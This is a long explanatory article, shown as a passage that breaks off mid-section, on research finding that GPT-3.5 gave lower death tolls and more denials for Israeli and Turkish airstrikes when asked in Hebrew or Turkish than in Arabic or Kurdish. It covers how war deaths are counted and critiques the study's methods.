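# How the language of a question changes chatbot estimates of war deaths

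## How war deaths are counted and how a chatbot arrives at a number

People on either side of a war can ask a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, in their own language, how many people died in an attack, and the answer may depend on which language they use. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, about Israeli and Turkish airstrikes in the languages of both sides. On average, its death tolls were about a third lower in the attacker's language. Understanding this gap requires some knowledge of how people count war deaths and how a language model produces a number.

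### One strike, several tolls

A fatality is a person killed. Casualties include the wounded, although news reports often use the word for the dead alone. On 11 November 2026, an Israeli airstrike on Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis, in the southern Gaza Strip, killed six people and injured 27, according to Arab News' *Palestinians face deadly winter and record levels of settler violence*. The strike therefore caused six fatalities and 33 casualties, and either number could be a correct answer to a question about "casualties".

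Even when every source counts only deaths, the total depends on when the count is made. A count from the evening of a strike leaves out people who die of their wounds a week later and bodies still under the rubble. The *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) from OCHA, the United Nations' humanitarian office, gives 51 fatalities in Gaza for the last week of November, which includes both people killed that week and people who died of older wounds. The Gaza Health Ministry also adds earlier deaths to its total in batches, once a committee has approved the records. El Balad's *ارتقاء 3 شهداء في غارة إسرائيلية بتل الهوى* relays a November bulletin that listed nine dead who had reached hospitals in the previous 48 hours and added 12 earlier deaths to the cumulative count. Articles published on the day of a strike often stay online with that day's number.

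Counts also differ in which deaths they include. A hospital counts the bodies that reach it, while an army may count only the fighters it thinks it hit. Some tallies don't separate civilians from fighters, and some leave out people who died because the war cut them off from food or medical care. A breakdown by age and sex may also cover only some of the dead. The one in OCHA's *Reported impact snapshot* (2026), dated August, covers only people whom the ministry had fully identified by the end of 2025.

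### Reasons to bend the count

An attacker that kills civilians risks opposition at home and sanctions from abroad, so it has a motive to deny the strike or give a low figure. Drawing on earlier conflict research, Steinert and Kazenwadel argue that the risk is greatest when everyone can tell who struck and the strike was indiscriminate. Airstrikes often meet both conditions. Governments can also spread their version through media they control. The targeted group has the opposite motive, because a high toll, especially of children, can win international sympathy and damage the attacker's reputation.

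The incentives are reversed for soldiers' deaths. Each side tends to under-report its own losses and over-report the other's, according to staff at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project that records war deaths worldwide, cited in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024). Counts of Russian and Ukrainian losses show the same pattern. So the idea that attackers understate deaths holds best for civilians, since an army that boasts of killing enemy fighters may well publish a higher number than the other side does.

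Independent reporters have no such stake, but they miss deaths too. Blocked roads and dead phone lines keep them away, and some of them die on the job. Violence in the countryside also gets less coverage than violence in towns. Vesco and colleagues cite research that found international news covered only 28.5% of the deadly attacks insurgents started in Afghanistan in 2008. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) reports that foreign journalists have entered Gaza only on escorted visits under Israeli military control. Local journalists therefore do nearly all the first-hand reporting there.

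### The Gaza toll in late 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Gaza Health Ministry reported that 74,808 Palestinians had been killed and 176,416 wounded since 7 October 2023, according to Europa Press' *Aumentan a más de 74.800 los muertos por la ofensiva de Israel*. The death toll includes 1,735 people killed after the October 2025 ceasefire.

The usual reason for distrusting Gaza's Health Ministry is that it is part of the Hamas-led government. Shurafa and Magdy (2026) write in *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000 as Israel launches strikes* that its staff are medical professionals and that UN agencies and independent experts regard its detailed records as generally reliable. The ministry doesn't separate civilians from militants, but it reports that women and children make up about half of the dead.

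Early in the war, Israeli officials accused the ministry of inflating its numbers. But in January 2026, senior officers told Israeli journalists that the military's own estimate was around 70,000 dead, not including the missing, according to Reuters' *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza*. That was close to the ministry's count that week of 71,667. Liebermann and Dahman (2026), in *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza*, report that a military spokesperson then said the published details did not reflect official data, and that the military had never publicly acknowledged a toll of its own.

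An independent household survey produced a higher estimate. It was published in *The Lancet Global Health*, with Michael Spagat of Royal Holloway, University of London, as lead author, and is described in Reuters' *Gaza Deaths in War's First 15 Months Higher Than Reported, Study Says* (2026). Interviewers visited 2,000 households over seven days from 30 December 2024 and asked each to list members who had been killed. The researchers weighted each person in the sample by the number of people in Gaza they represented, then added up the weighted deaths. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, when the ministry was reporting about 49,000, which would mean the official count had missed roughly a third of the violent deaths. They separately estimated some 16,300 non-violent deaths.

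Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer and professor emeritus at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin examined the survey's released data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims*. *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026) reports their warning that the survey's estimate may count some deaths twice. If they are right, the true toll is closer to the ministry's figure than the survey suggests. Their objection is no reason to think the ministry's count is too high, because the survey did not use the ministry's records.

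The survey's figure of 75,200 and the ministry's 74,808 are almost two years apart, so their similarity doesn't show that the two sources agree.

### The Uppsala dataset

To find out how many people died in one village on one day, rather than in a whole war, researchers often use UCDP's Georeferenced Event Dataset (GED). Steinert and Kazenwadel took their airstrikes from it. The current version covers 1989 to the end of 2025. *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook Version 26.1* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor used armed force against another organised actor or civilians and caused at least one direct death, at a specific place and date. Each entry names the two sides, gives the date and the coordinates with a score for how precise they are, and lists the source articles. Where possible, it also records who first supplied the information, such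 as police, eyewitnesses or a rebel spokesman.

Every entry carries three figures for deaths:

- The low estimate is the most conservative figure in the sources.
- The best estimate is the one the coders consider most reliable.
- The high estimate is the highest figure they still find credible, so wild claims stay out.

The coders work from local, national and international news and from reports by aid groups and international bodies, though Steinert and Kazenwadel say the figures rest largely on international media. When in doubt, the coders choose the lower figure. Högbladh says the dataset is meant to make conflicts comparable, not to give the most complete and accurate picture of any single conflict.

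Vesco and colleagues explain that the low and high figures reflect disagreement and doubt in the sources, not a margin of error, and that in about half of all entries the low figure equals the best one. Some precise-looking numbers also stand for vague words. If an article says that "many" people died, the coder enters 3, and if it says "dozens", the coder enters 24.

To measure the doubt, the researchers used expert elicitation, in which people with inside knowledge put probabilities on something nobody can observe directly. Thirteen UCDP coders answered a questionnaire in May and June 2023. For a series of recorded tolls, they judged how likely it was that the true number lay in each of several ranges. One coder, given a recorded toll of 13 in a well-reported conflict, put 64% on exactly 13, about 15% on fewer and about 21% on more. The researchers then fitted a statistical curve to all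 the answers to extend them to tolls outside the questionnaire.

The coders thought their own dataset undercounted deaths in most events, with the largest proportional undercounts in small ones. Where GED records one death, the curve fitted to their estimates averages about two. Where it records 100, the average is around 130. The curve falls below GED's count only above roughly 23,000 deaths. These estimates are the beliefs of 13 people who know the sources well, and they cover only events that someone reported. The figures come from the 2024 version of the study, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* has since published as *The underreported death toll of wars* (2026).

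GED is therefore a usable but rough standard for checking a chatbot's answers. If GED records 100 deaths in a strike, a chatbot's answer of 130 may be closer to the truth. But if GED records 3 and the chatbot answers 30, the gap is hard to explain by cautious coding. Comparing answers across languages can reveal an error without GED. If the same question about the same strike yields 5 in one language and 9 in another, at least one answer must be false, whatever the true toll.

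### How a language model produces a number

A language model is a program that continues text. During training, it processes a very large amount of text, called the training data, and adjusts billions of internal values to get better at predicting each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) from the ones before it. Training does not produce a table of airstrikes that the model can search. When asked how many people died in the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is, selects one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

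If a strike appears often in the training data with a consistent death toll, the chatbot is likely to give the right number. If the strike rarely appears, the chatbot recalls it poorly (researchers call such facts long-tail knowledge) and may give a number that often appears near similar words, a tendency known as co-occurrence bias. Invented facts like this are often called hallucinations, and the sentences containing them read as smoothly as correct ones.

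The prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it answers, also affects the result. It usually includes hidden instructions about the role the chatbot should play. When Steinert and Kazenwadel tried the standard instruction that the model was a helpful assistant, too many answers lacked an exact number. They told it instead that it was an expert in quantitative military history, and it gave exact figures. Those figures are precise partly because of the instruction, so their precision shouldn't be taken as a sign of knowledge.

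Temperature is the setting that controls how much the answers vary when someone repeats a question. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% to "5", 30% to "9" and 20% to "12". At temperature 1, it draws from those probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above zero, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At 0.6, the value Steinert and Kazenwadel used, the probabilities become about 61%, 26% and 13%. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. The spread of answers therefore depends partly on this setting, so a narrow spread doesn't mean that the toll is certain.

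Training data are also very uneven across languages. These models work best in English, so Steinert and Kazenwadel left out wars involving English-speaking countries. They put the number of speakers at roughly 380 million for Arabic and 9 million for Hebrew, and at 90 to 100 million for Turkish and 15 to 20 million for Kurmanji, the most widely spoken form of Kurdish. The number of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text exists in a language, but gaps this wide probably carry over into the training data.

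A question in Hebrew makes a model likely to answer in Hebrew, using patterns it learned mostly from Hebrew text. Steinert and Kazenwadel write that the language of the prompt largely determines which part of the training data an answer draws on. That's a simplification, since a model doesn't store each language separately and some of what it learns in one carries over to others. But the prompt's language has enough influence to matter when newspapers in one language covered a strike for days and newspapers in the other hardly mentioned it.

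The answers described so far rest only on training, so they become outdated. The Gaza ministry's total passed 73,000 in June 2026 and, according to ABC News' *Palestinian death toll in Gaza war rises above 74,000* (2026), 74,000 in September. Training data that ended in the summer can't include the later figure. A search-connected chatbot avoids this by first searching the web and adding the text of the pages it finds to the prompt. Its answer then depends heavily on which pages the search returns, and a search in Arabic tends to return Arabic pages.

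Those pages may give the same number but present it very differently. El Balad, an Egyptian outlet writing in Arabic, attributes the toll to the Palestinian health ministry in Gaza and calls the dead martyrs. Europa Press, writing in Spanish, takes its toll from the same ministry and says in its first sentence that Hamas controls the authorities behind the figure. Outlets writing in the same language can also differ in this way. AlShebli and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 English-language articles from the war's first year and found that the *New York Times*, the BBC and CNN used words that cast doubt on Palestinian death tolls more often than on Israeli ones, while Al Jazeera English showed little or no such difference.

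## Israeli airstrikes in Gaza: GPT-3.5 asked in Hebrew and Arabic

If Hebrew and Arabic newspapers cover the same airstrike unequally, a model trained on both may repeat the difference in its answers. Steinert and Kazenwadel, a political scientist and a physicist, tested GPT-3.5 for this, predicting that it would report fewer deaths in the attacker's language than in the targeted group's. Their July 2023 preprint covered ten Israeli and ten Turkish strikes, and the later article in the *Journal of Peace Research* covered 50 of each.

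### From a dataset entry to 5,000 answers

The researchers chose airstrikes because the death tolls are often disputed and because only one side in each conflict has an air force, which leaves little doubt about who carried out a strike. They also asked about other events, such as arrests, but ChatGPT gave too few numbers to analyse.

To find the strikes, the researchers searched the column of source articles in GED, the Uppsala dataset, for the word "airstrike", then drew 50 of the matching entries at random for each conflict. This search would have missed any attack that reporters called only a raid or a bombing. Since GED relies largely on international media, every strike in the sample had reached the foreign press. GPT-3.5 was therefore more likely to have information about these strikes than about ones that only local reporters covered.

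Each question named the attacker, the date and the place. One of them asked for the number of people killed in the Israeli airstrike on 21 August 2014 in the Nuseirat refugee camp. A program put the questions to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets software send text to the model without going through the ChatGPT website. For Hebrew, it worked in four steps:

1. It told GPT-3.5 to act as a professional translator and had it translate the role description, an expert in quantitative military history, into Hebrew. The temperature was zero, so that the same text would produce the same translation each time.
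2. It had GPT-3.5 translate the question in the same way.
3. It gave the Hebrew role and the Hebrew question to GPT-3.5 in a new session that contained no English, and collected 50 answers at a temperature of 0.6.
4. It had GPT-3.5 translate the answers into English, and saved the whole exchange in a log.

The program then did the same in Arabic. Every step began in a new session so that earlier messages wouldn't affect later ones. The researchers coded the translated answers by hand, recording deaths, injuries and civilian deaths. Native speakers checked a random sample of questions and answers in each language.

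Asking GPT-3.5 about each of 50 Israeli strikes 50 times in Hebrew and 50 times in Arabic produces 5,000 answers. The repetitions are necessary because the answers vary at this temperature, and an average of 50 is much steadier than a single answer. But they don't increase the number of strikes in the sample. Asking about Nuseirat 50 times shows well how GPT-3.5 answers about that strike, but gives no information about the other 49.

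### The Nuseirat strike

At about 1:30 a.m. on 21 August 2014, an Israeli drone fired a missile at people on a street in Nuseirat, a camp in the central Gaza Strip. Al Mezan (2014), a Palestinian human rights group, names two men who died, Omar Tayseer Abu Nada, 27, and Jom'a Ibrahim Matar, 30. Two other Palestinian rights groups, the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, in a press release carried by Scoop as *Israeli Forces Continue Their Offensive on Gaza Amidst Threats to Expand It* (2014), and Al-Haq (2014), in its log of the war, also report two deaths and describe the dead as members of an armed group. The news agency AFP reported one death in the camp that day, in a story carried by The Financial Express as *Israeli strikes kill 15 on day 45 of Gaza war*.

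The best answer is therefore two, and an answer of one would be an understandable error. None of the three Palestinian groups inflated this toll, although all three condemned the Israeli campaign. They differ only in how they describe the victims. Al Mezan refers to a group of people in the street and doesn't mention any armed group.

The attacker, date and place in the question fit at least two strikes. Al-Haq also lists a strike at noon that day on the home of two families in the same camp. A second missile destroyed the house half an hour later, and Al-Haq records no deaths. The next day's press release from Al Mezan (2014) lists no further deaths in Nuseirat for the rest of 21 August. A chatbot that answered "nobody" would be right about the noon strike. The word "killed" points to the strike at 1:30 only for someone who already knows that the noon strike killed no one.

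Inconsistent place names also make strikes harder to identify. On the morning of 22 August, a missile killed two more men at a farm. Al Mezan places the farm in the Nuseirat camp, and Al-Haq places it east of al-Zawayda, a nearby town. If a model's answer mixed up the two days, the number would still be two, and a researcher checking only the number would mark it correct.

Al Mezan's release of 21 August covers the Nuseirat strike in one sentence. The same page also lists ten people killed in a house in Rafah an hour later, five members of one family killed on farmland in Gaza City, four men killed while digging graves, and a total of 2,090 Palestinians killed since 7 July. Co-occurrence bias could lead a model to attach any of these numbers to Nuseirat, although a human reader can tell what each one refers to.

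### What "34% lower" means

Across the strikes, GPT-3.5 gave death tolls that were on average 34% (±11 percentage points) lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. Its figures for injured people and civilian deaths also tended to be lower in Hebrew.

The 34% isn't an ordinary percentage. For each strike, Steinert and Kazenwadel averaged the usable answers in each language, which gave one Hebrew toll and one Arabic toll. They then calculated:

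gap = (Arabic toll − Hebrew toll) ÷ (half the sum of the two tolls)

and averaged the gaps over all strikes for which both languages had produced a toll. Suppose the Arabic average for a strike is 12 and the Hebrew average is 8. The difference is 4, the midpoint between the tolls is 10, and the gap is 40%. In everyday terms, 8 is 33% below 12, and 12 is 50% above 8. The formula always gives a value between those two.

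The researchers divided by the midpoint to reduce the effect of extreme cases on the average. If a strike had a toll of 1 in Hebrew and 30 in Arabic, dividing by the Hebrew toll would give 2,900%, and that strike would dominate the average. Dividing by the midpoint gives 187%, and no strike can exceed 200%.

If every strike had the same ratio between its two tolls, the result would translate like this:

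| Gap by the study's formula | Hebrew toll below the Arabic one | Arabic toll above the Hebrew one |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (the average minus 11 points) | 21% | 26% |
| 34% (the average) | 29% | 41% |
| 45% (the average plus 11 points) | 37% | 58% |

"34% lower in Hebrew" somewhat overstates the gap as most people would understand it, and "34% higher in Arabic" understates it. The second version reached the public. A University of Zurich press release, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, quotes Steinert as saying that the Arabic estimates were 34% higher on average. The Jerusalem Post repeated the quotation, and blue News (2024), a Swiss outlet, wrote that the Arabic figures were a third higher. The press release also says the question was about civilian casualties, but the researchers had asked about everyone killed.

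Each strike counts equally in the average, so the 34% can't be used to calculate how many deaths in total would be missing from the Hebrew answers. Tolls of 3 and 2 produce a gap of 40%, and so do tolls of 120 and 80. For small strikes like the one in Nuseirat, a difference of one death can produce a large percentage gap.

The uncertainty of 11 points is a standard error, an estimate of how much the average would typically change if the researchers drew a different set of strikes. The 34-point gap is about three times as large, so chance in which strikes were drawn is unlikely to explain it.

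However, the gap between the Hebrew and Arabic tolls must have varied a lot from strike to strike. A standard error equals the spread between strikes divided by the square root of their number, so a standard error of 11 points implies a spread of about 78 points with 50 strikes, or 60 with 30 usable strikes. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve around 34%, Hebrew gave the higher toll in about three strikes out of ten. Adding a third to a Hebrew answer therefore can't correct it for a particular strike.

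The gap also doesn't show which language's answer was closer to the truth. If GPT-3.5 had given 8 deaths in Hebrew and 12 in Arabic for the Nuseirat strike, both answers would be badly wrong, though the Hebrew one would be closer. This matters because the researchers later found that the model's Arabic tolls were well above those in Arabic news reports.

### Why the preprint's number was smaller

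The gap of 27 ± 11% in the preprint's abstract covers both conflicts. For Hebrew and Arabic alone, Steinert and Kazenwadel reported 26 ± 9%, which is the number to compare with the later 34 ± 11%.

The obvious change from the preprint to the article is the amount of data. The preprint asked about ten strikes ten times in each language, giving 100 answers in Hebrew and 100 in Arabic, while the article had 2,500 in each. The eight-point increase is smaller than the uncertainty of either result, so the use of different strikes could easily account for it.

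Part of the increase may also come from a change in how the gap was calculated. The preprint gives no formula and describes the gap only as the percentage by which one language differs from the other. If the researchers used an ordinary percentage in the preprint, its 26% would become 30% under the article's formula, which would account for about half of the increase. The two versions don't show whether the calculation changed.

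More surprisingly, the uncertainty rose from 9 to 11 points with five times as many strikes. If the gap had varied as much among the new strikes as among the first ten, the uncertainty would have fallen to about 4 points. Assuming the researchers calculated both uncertainties the same way, the gap varied much more from strike to strike in the larger sample.

Of the first ten strikes, eight had a higher death toll in the Arabic answers and one had a lower toll. For the other strike, only the Arabic answers contained a toll. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 reported slightly more injured people in Hebrew than in Arabic, and the researchers suggested that Hebrew sources might describe people as injured where Arabic ones describe them as killed. With 50 strikes, GPT-3.5 reported more injured people in Arabic too, and the article no longer offers that explanation.

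### Answers that denied the strike

Some answers gave no death toll for the strike in question. Steinert and Kazenwadel called an answer evasive if it denied that the strike had happened or described a different event, sometimes an attack by the opposing side. If GPT-3.5 only wrote that it didn't know the exact number of dead, they didn't count the answer as evasive, but they left it out of the averages as well. Such vague answers were also more common in the attacker's language.

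The researchers report 50 evasive answers in Hebrew and seven in Arabic. They asked the same questions the same number of times in each language, so Hebrew speakers would get a denial or an answer about the wrong event about seven times as often. The preprint reported 29 and five, a ratio of almost six. The international press had covered all of these strikes, and the researchers take the denials as a sign that Hebrew media had written little or nothing about them.

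The article doesn't give the total that the evasive answers come from, so it is harder to tell how common they were overall. If the total is the 2,500 answers in each language, the 50 evasive Hebrew answers make up only 2%. But the researchers also write that counting evasive answers as zero deaths would raise the average gap to more than 50%, and 2% is too few for that. Even if all 50 were about a single strike, reducing its Hebrew toll to zero and raising its gap to the maximum of 200%, the average over 50 strikes would rise only from 34% to about 37%.

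The same claim fits the numbers in the preprint, where 29 of 100 Hebrew answers and five of 100 Arabic answers were evasive. Counting these as zeros lowers the Hebrew average by 29% and the Arabic average by 5%, which widens a uniform gap of 26% to about 54%. The sentence about "more than 50%" is nearly identical in both versions, so it may be left over from the smaller dataset. The 50 in the article could also be a percentage, in which case half of all Hebrew answers were evasive and counting them as zeros would widen the gap to around 90%.

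Depending on the reading, a Hebrew speaker would get a denial either once in 50 questions or once in two. Steinert and Kazenwadel first put their query script and dataset online for the preprint, and according to the article, the logs behind its analysis are also available. Counting the evasive answers in those logs could show which reading is right. Until someone does, the ratio between the languages is safer to cite than the figure of more than 50%.

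Whether to count a denial as zero deaths is debatable. The researchers argue in the preprint that a person who uses an ordinary search engine will still see the few pages that mention a strike, while a person who gets a denial from a chatbot is left with the impression that nobody died. That fairly describes the effect of an answer stating that no such strike took place. But an answer about a different event may leave the user with a number that is too high, and a person who reads that the chatbot knows of no such strike may look elsewhere. The article reports the evasive answers separately, which avoids having to guess how people interpret them.

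### What the answers described

In a separate test, Steinert and Kazenwadel examined how GPT-3.5 described the strikes without being asked for a number. They told it to act as a helpful advisor and asked what had happened in an Israeli airstrike on a given date and in a given place.

The Arabic answers mentioned civilian deaths more than twice as often as the Hebrew answers, female victims three times as often, and children being killed six times as often. They referred to the United Nations 13 times, while the Hebrew answers never did. Statements that the international community had condemned the strike were 11 times as common in Arabic. The word "terrorist" was more than six times as common in Hebrew.

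The most frequent words differed too. The researchers removed filler words such as "the" and counted words with the same stem, such as "injured" and "injuries", together. "Hamas" was the fourth most common stem in the Hebrew answers but wasn't among the top 15 in Arabic. In the preprint's lists, the stems for "rocket", "fire" and "military" appear only for Hebrew, and those for "death", "civilian" and "children" only for Arabic. Hebrew speakers would mostly have read about an operation against an armed organisation, while Arabic speakers would mostly have read about an attack on a population.

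The researchers interpret mentions of civilians and children as claims of indiscriminate violence, meaning violence not aimed at particular people. This is a loose measure, because a missile aimed precisely at a commander can also kill the family next door, and mentioning the family doesn't necessarily imply that the attacker fired at random. The references to human rights, the UN and international condemnation are better evidence of an accusation.

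It is also hard to judge how strong these contrasts are. "Six times as often" could mean six mentions against one or 600 against 100, and the only raw count in the text is the 13 references to the UN, which could come from a handful of answers. The multiples are identical in the preprint and the article, although the main test grew from ten strikes to 50, so they are probably still based on the first ten.

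The researchers compared the Hebrew answers with the Arabic ones but didn't check either against what had happened in each strike. For the Nuseirat strike, an answer that mentioned dead children would be false, because both victims were adult men, while an answer that mentioned militants would agree with two of the three Palestinian groups. For the strike that hit the family on farmland in Gaza City eight hours later, the reverse would be true. Al Mezan lists three children, aged 4, 6 and 13, among the five dead, so an answer that left them out would omit the main fact. The test therefore establishes that the answers in the two languages emphasised different things, but not which language distorted more.

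### How far the design shaped the result

Before the main test, Steinert and Kazenwadel tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that most often produced a number. They told GPT-3.5 to answer as a military historian for the same reason, and because the number of inexact answers under the standard instruction had varied by language. There is no sign that they made these choices to get a larger gap between the Hebrew and Arabic estimates.

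Telling GPT-3.5 to be a military historian changes what the result describes, because ordinary users don't do this and might have received a vague answer where the researchers received a toll. The researchers assume that a long conversation in which someone keeps asking for an exact number would produce similar answers, but they don't test this. If GPT-3.5 tended to be vaguer in Hebrew, the role may have replaced that vagueness with guesses, and a real Hebrew speaker would more often have gotten no number than a low one. The 34% is best understood as the gap between answers from a model pushed to give a figure. The study also reports only one wording, so it doesn't show how much the gap would change if people asked in their own words.

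Using GPT-3.5 as the translator is a more serious weakness. It let the researchers run thousands of queries without hiring translators. The risk of error is small for the answers, since "12 people" is hard to mistranslate, but greater for the questions. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3.5 produced one Hebrew version of each question, and the program used that version 50 times. A mistake in it would affect every Hebrew answer about that strike, so repeating the question wouldn't average the error out.

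Place names are the most likely source of translation mistakes. English-language reports of the Nuseirat strike alone spell the name three ways (Nuseirat, Nusseirat and Nussairat), though it is a single name in Arabic. When GPT-3.5 translated the question into Arabic, it only had to restore the original name. For Hebrew it had to choose a spelling, and an unusual one would have made it harder for the model to connect the question with any Hebrew text about the camp. Some of the denials in Hebrew could therefore be the result of poor spelling rather than of what Hebrew newspapers covered. The native speakers may have caught errors like this, but the article doesn't report how many questions they checked or how many mistakes they found. Having them translate all 50 short questions would have removed the doubt and taken little work.

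The averages also leave out every strike for which either language produced no usable toll, because the formula requires a toll in both languages to calculate a gap. Missing tolls were more common in Hebrew, so the excluded strikes were probably those about which GPT-3.5 gave Hebrew speakers the least information. The 34% applies only to strikes with a usable toll in both languages. The article calls the number of these strikes N but doesn't report its value, so it is unclear whether the average is based on 48 strikes or on 25.

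All the Israeli-Palestinian events in the study are Israeli attacks on Palestinians, so Hebrew is always the attacker's language and Arabic always the targeted group's. The same results would appear if GPT-3.5 simply tended to produce larger numbers in Arabic, whatever the subject. The most helpful comparison, which the study lacks, would be to ask in both languages about Palestinian attacks that killed Israelis. If GPT-3.5 gives higher tolls in the targeted group's language, the Hebrew tolls should be higher for those attacks. Questions about disasters in countries where people speak neither language, such as an earthquake in Chile, would show how much Hebrew and Arabic answers differ when neither public has a stake in the toll.

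A third language would have been useful for the same reason. Without one, nobody can tell whether the estimates in Hebrew were unusually low, those in Arabic were unusually high, or both. The researchers avoided English because GPT-3.5 performed so much better in it, but they could have used Spanish or French. Instead, they repeated the whole test with a second pair of languages, where the attacker's language, Turkish, has far more speakers than the language of the people under attack.

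## Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets: the same test in Turkish and Kurdish

Arabic has about 40 times as many speakers as Hebrew, so GPT-3.5 may have given higher death tolls in Arabic simply because it had learned from far more Arabic text. Comparing Turkish with Kurdish helps test this explanation. Turkish, the attacker's language, has roughly five times as many speakers as Kurmanji, the form of Kurdish that Steinert and Kazenwadel used. If the number of speakers explained the difference, the tolls should be higher in Turkish.

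The strikes were part of Turkey's war with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a Kurdish armed group that dissolved in May 2025. The war has killed more than 37,000 people since 1984. Turkish aircraft hit targets in south-eastern Turkey and northern Iraq, two regions where many people speak Kurmanji Kurdish. One question was how many people the Turkish airstrike on 8 August 2015 killed in Midyat, a town in south-eastern Turkey. The researchers followed the same procedure as for Gaza.

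### Higher tolls in the smaller language

By the study's formula, GPT-3.5's death tolls were on average 33% (±12 percentage points) lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. If the ratio was the same for every strike, this means the Turkish toll was about 28% below the Kurdish one. GPT-3.5 also reported more injured people and more civilian deaths in Kurdish.

The preprint, which covered ten strikes, had found a gap of 28 ± 12%. The Kurdish answers gave a higher toll for seven strikes, two didn't fit the pattern, and for the last one only the Kurdish answers contained a toll. As in Gaza, the average gap is a poor predictor of the gap for any particular strike.

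The gap is almost identical to the 34% for Hebrew and Arabic, but that is partly luck. Both results are uncertain enough that the true gaps could easily differ by 15 percentage points in either direction. Estimated tolls were higher in the targeted group's language in both tests, but these results don't establish that the gap is about a third in every conflict.

The number of speakers can't explain this agreement. Tolls were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, which has fewer speakers, but they were also higher in Kurdish than in Turkish, which has more.

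However, the number of speakers is only a proxy for the amount of text in a language, and for Kurdish it is a poor one. *SIB-200* (Adelani et al., 2023), a test of language models in about 200 languages, lists how much material each language has on a scale from 0 to 5. Arabic is in class 5, Hebrew in class 3 and Kurmanji Kurdish in class 1, although Kurmanji has about twice as many speakers as Hebrew. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a study of AI and non-standard language, attributes the shortage to the historical suppression of Kurdish, which left few written texts. The gap between Kurdish and Turkish is therefore even larger when measured by text than by speakers. The argument against a simple size effect still holds, but with so little Kurdish text to learn from, GPT-3.5 may not have understood the Kurdish questions at all.

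### "Northern Iraq" and "Kurdistan"

When Steinert and Kazenwadel asked only what had happened in each strike, the Kurdish answers mentioned civilian deaths about 50% more often than the Turkish ones and deaths of children ten times as often. The Kurdish answers also referred to human rights 33% more often, and only they used the word "innocent".

The answers also named the region differently in the two languages. "Kurdistan" was among the five most frequent word stems in the preprint's Kurdish list but was absent from the Turkish list, which had "northern" and "Iraq" instead. The Kurdish list also included "guerrilla", which presents PKK members as fighters rather than criminals.

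In other respects, the Turkish and Kurdish answers were more alike than the Hebrew and Arabic ones. "PKK" was near the top of both lists, whereas "Hamas" had been common only in Hebrew. The word "terrorist" appeared 8% more often in Turkish than in Kurdish, while in Hebrew it had been more than six times as common as in Arabic. If the Kurdish answers mainly reflected media sympathetic to the PKK, "terrorist" should have been much rarer in them. GPT-3.5 may have filled gaps in its Kurdish training data with what it had learned from Turkish or English text, where the word is common.

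These multiples are as hard to judge as the Gaza ones. The Kurdish results have a further problem, because the researchers analysed English translations that GPT-3.5 had made of its own answers. The choice between "guerrilla", "fighter" and "terrorist" therefore depended partly on the translation.

### Thirteen captives in a cave

GPT-3.5 gave 52 evasive answers in Turkish and none in Kurdish. The preprint reports 38 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. As with the Hebrew figure, the article doesn't state how many answers the 52 were out of.

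Swissinfo's *Swiss study finds language distorts ChatGPT information on armed conflicts* quotes Steinert only on answers that denied a strike, which he said were more likely in the attacker's language. But GPT-3.5 also made a more revealing mistake when asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets, often describing 13 Turkish soldiers who had died in a cave.

These deaths happened, but the question was about a different result. In February 2021, Turkish forces attacked the PKK on Gara mountain in northern Iraq, first from the air and then with troops landed by helicopter, partly to free Turkish captives. In a cave used as a prison, the troops found the bodies of 13 Turkish citizens, including six soldiers and two police officers whom the PKK had seized in 2015 and 2016.

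Turkey said the PKK had executed the captives when the operation began, shooting 12 in the head and one in the shoulder. The PKK at first said Turkish bombs had killed them. It later said Turkish forces had used poison gas and then shot the captives to put the blame on the PKK. An autopsy report found that the captives had been shot in the head, which contradicts the PKK's first account. Relatives who saw the bodies also said they had been shot. The United States held the PKK responsible.

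If a chatbot answered a question about the strike in Midyat by describing the cave, it would get the date wrong by more than five years and the country wrong as well. More importantly, it would replace people killed by the Turkish air force with Turks killed, in Turkey's account, by the PKK. A Turkish speaker who wanted to know what the air force had done would read about Turkish suffering instead. Unlike a toll that is too low, which still shows that a strike killed someone on the other side, this answer would leave those victims out entirely.

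A model could make this mistake because reports on the operation share many words with a question about an airstrike, such as "Turkish", "air", "northern Iraq" and "killed". The deaths were also a major political story in Turkey, where President Erdoğan sued the main opposition leader for blaming him. A small strike on a Kurdish village would have produced far less Turkish text for a model to learn from.

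When an answer mentioned the cave, the researchers could recognise the mistake and exclude it from the averages. If GPT-3.5 had answered only "13", they could not have known where the number came from. For a strike with few deaths, a hidden mistake like this would raise the Turkish toll and narrow the gap, so such mistakes can't easily explain the low Turkish tolls.

Turkey counted 51 PKK dead at Gara, while the PKK admitted to 15, which is the usual pattern in claims about dead fighters. Steinert and Kazenwadel describe the strikes in their sample as aimed at alleged PKK members, so if GPT-3.5 had learned mostly from claims like these, it should have given higher tolls in Turkish. It gave higher tolls in Kurdish, so something else must have mattered more. Turkish media may have reported few tolls for these strikes, a possibility the researchers later examined in a news archive, or GPT-3.5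 may have produced high numbers in Kurdish for reasons unrelated to Kurdish reporting.

### How much Kurdish GPT-3.5 knew

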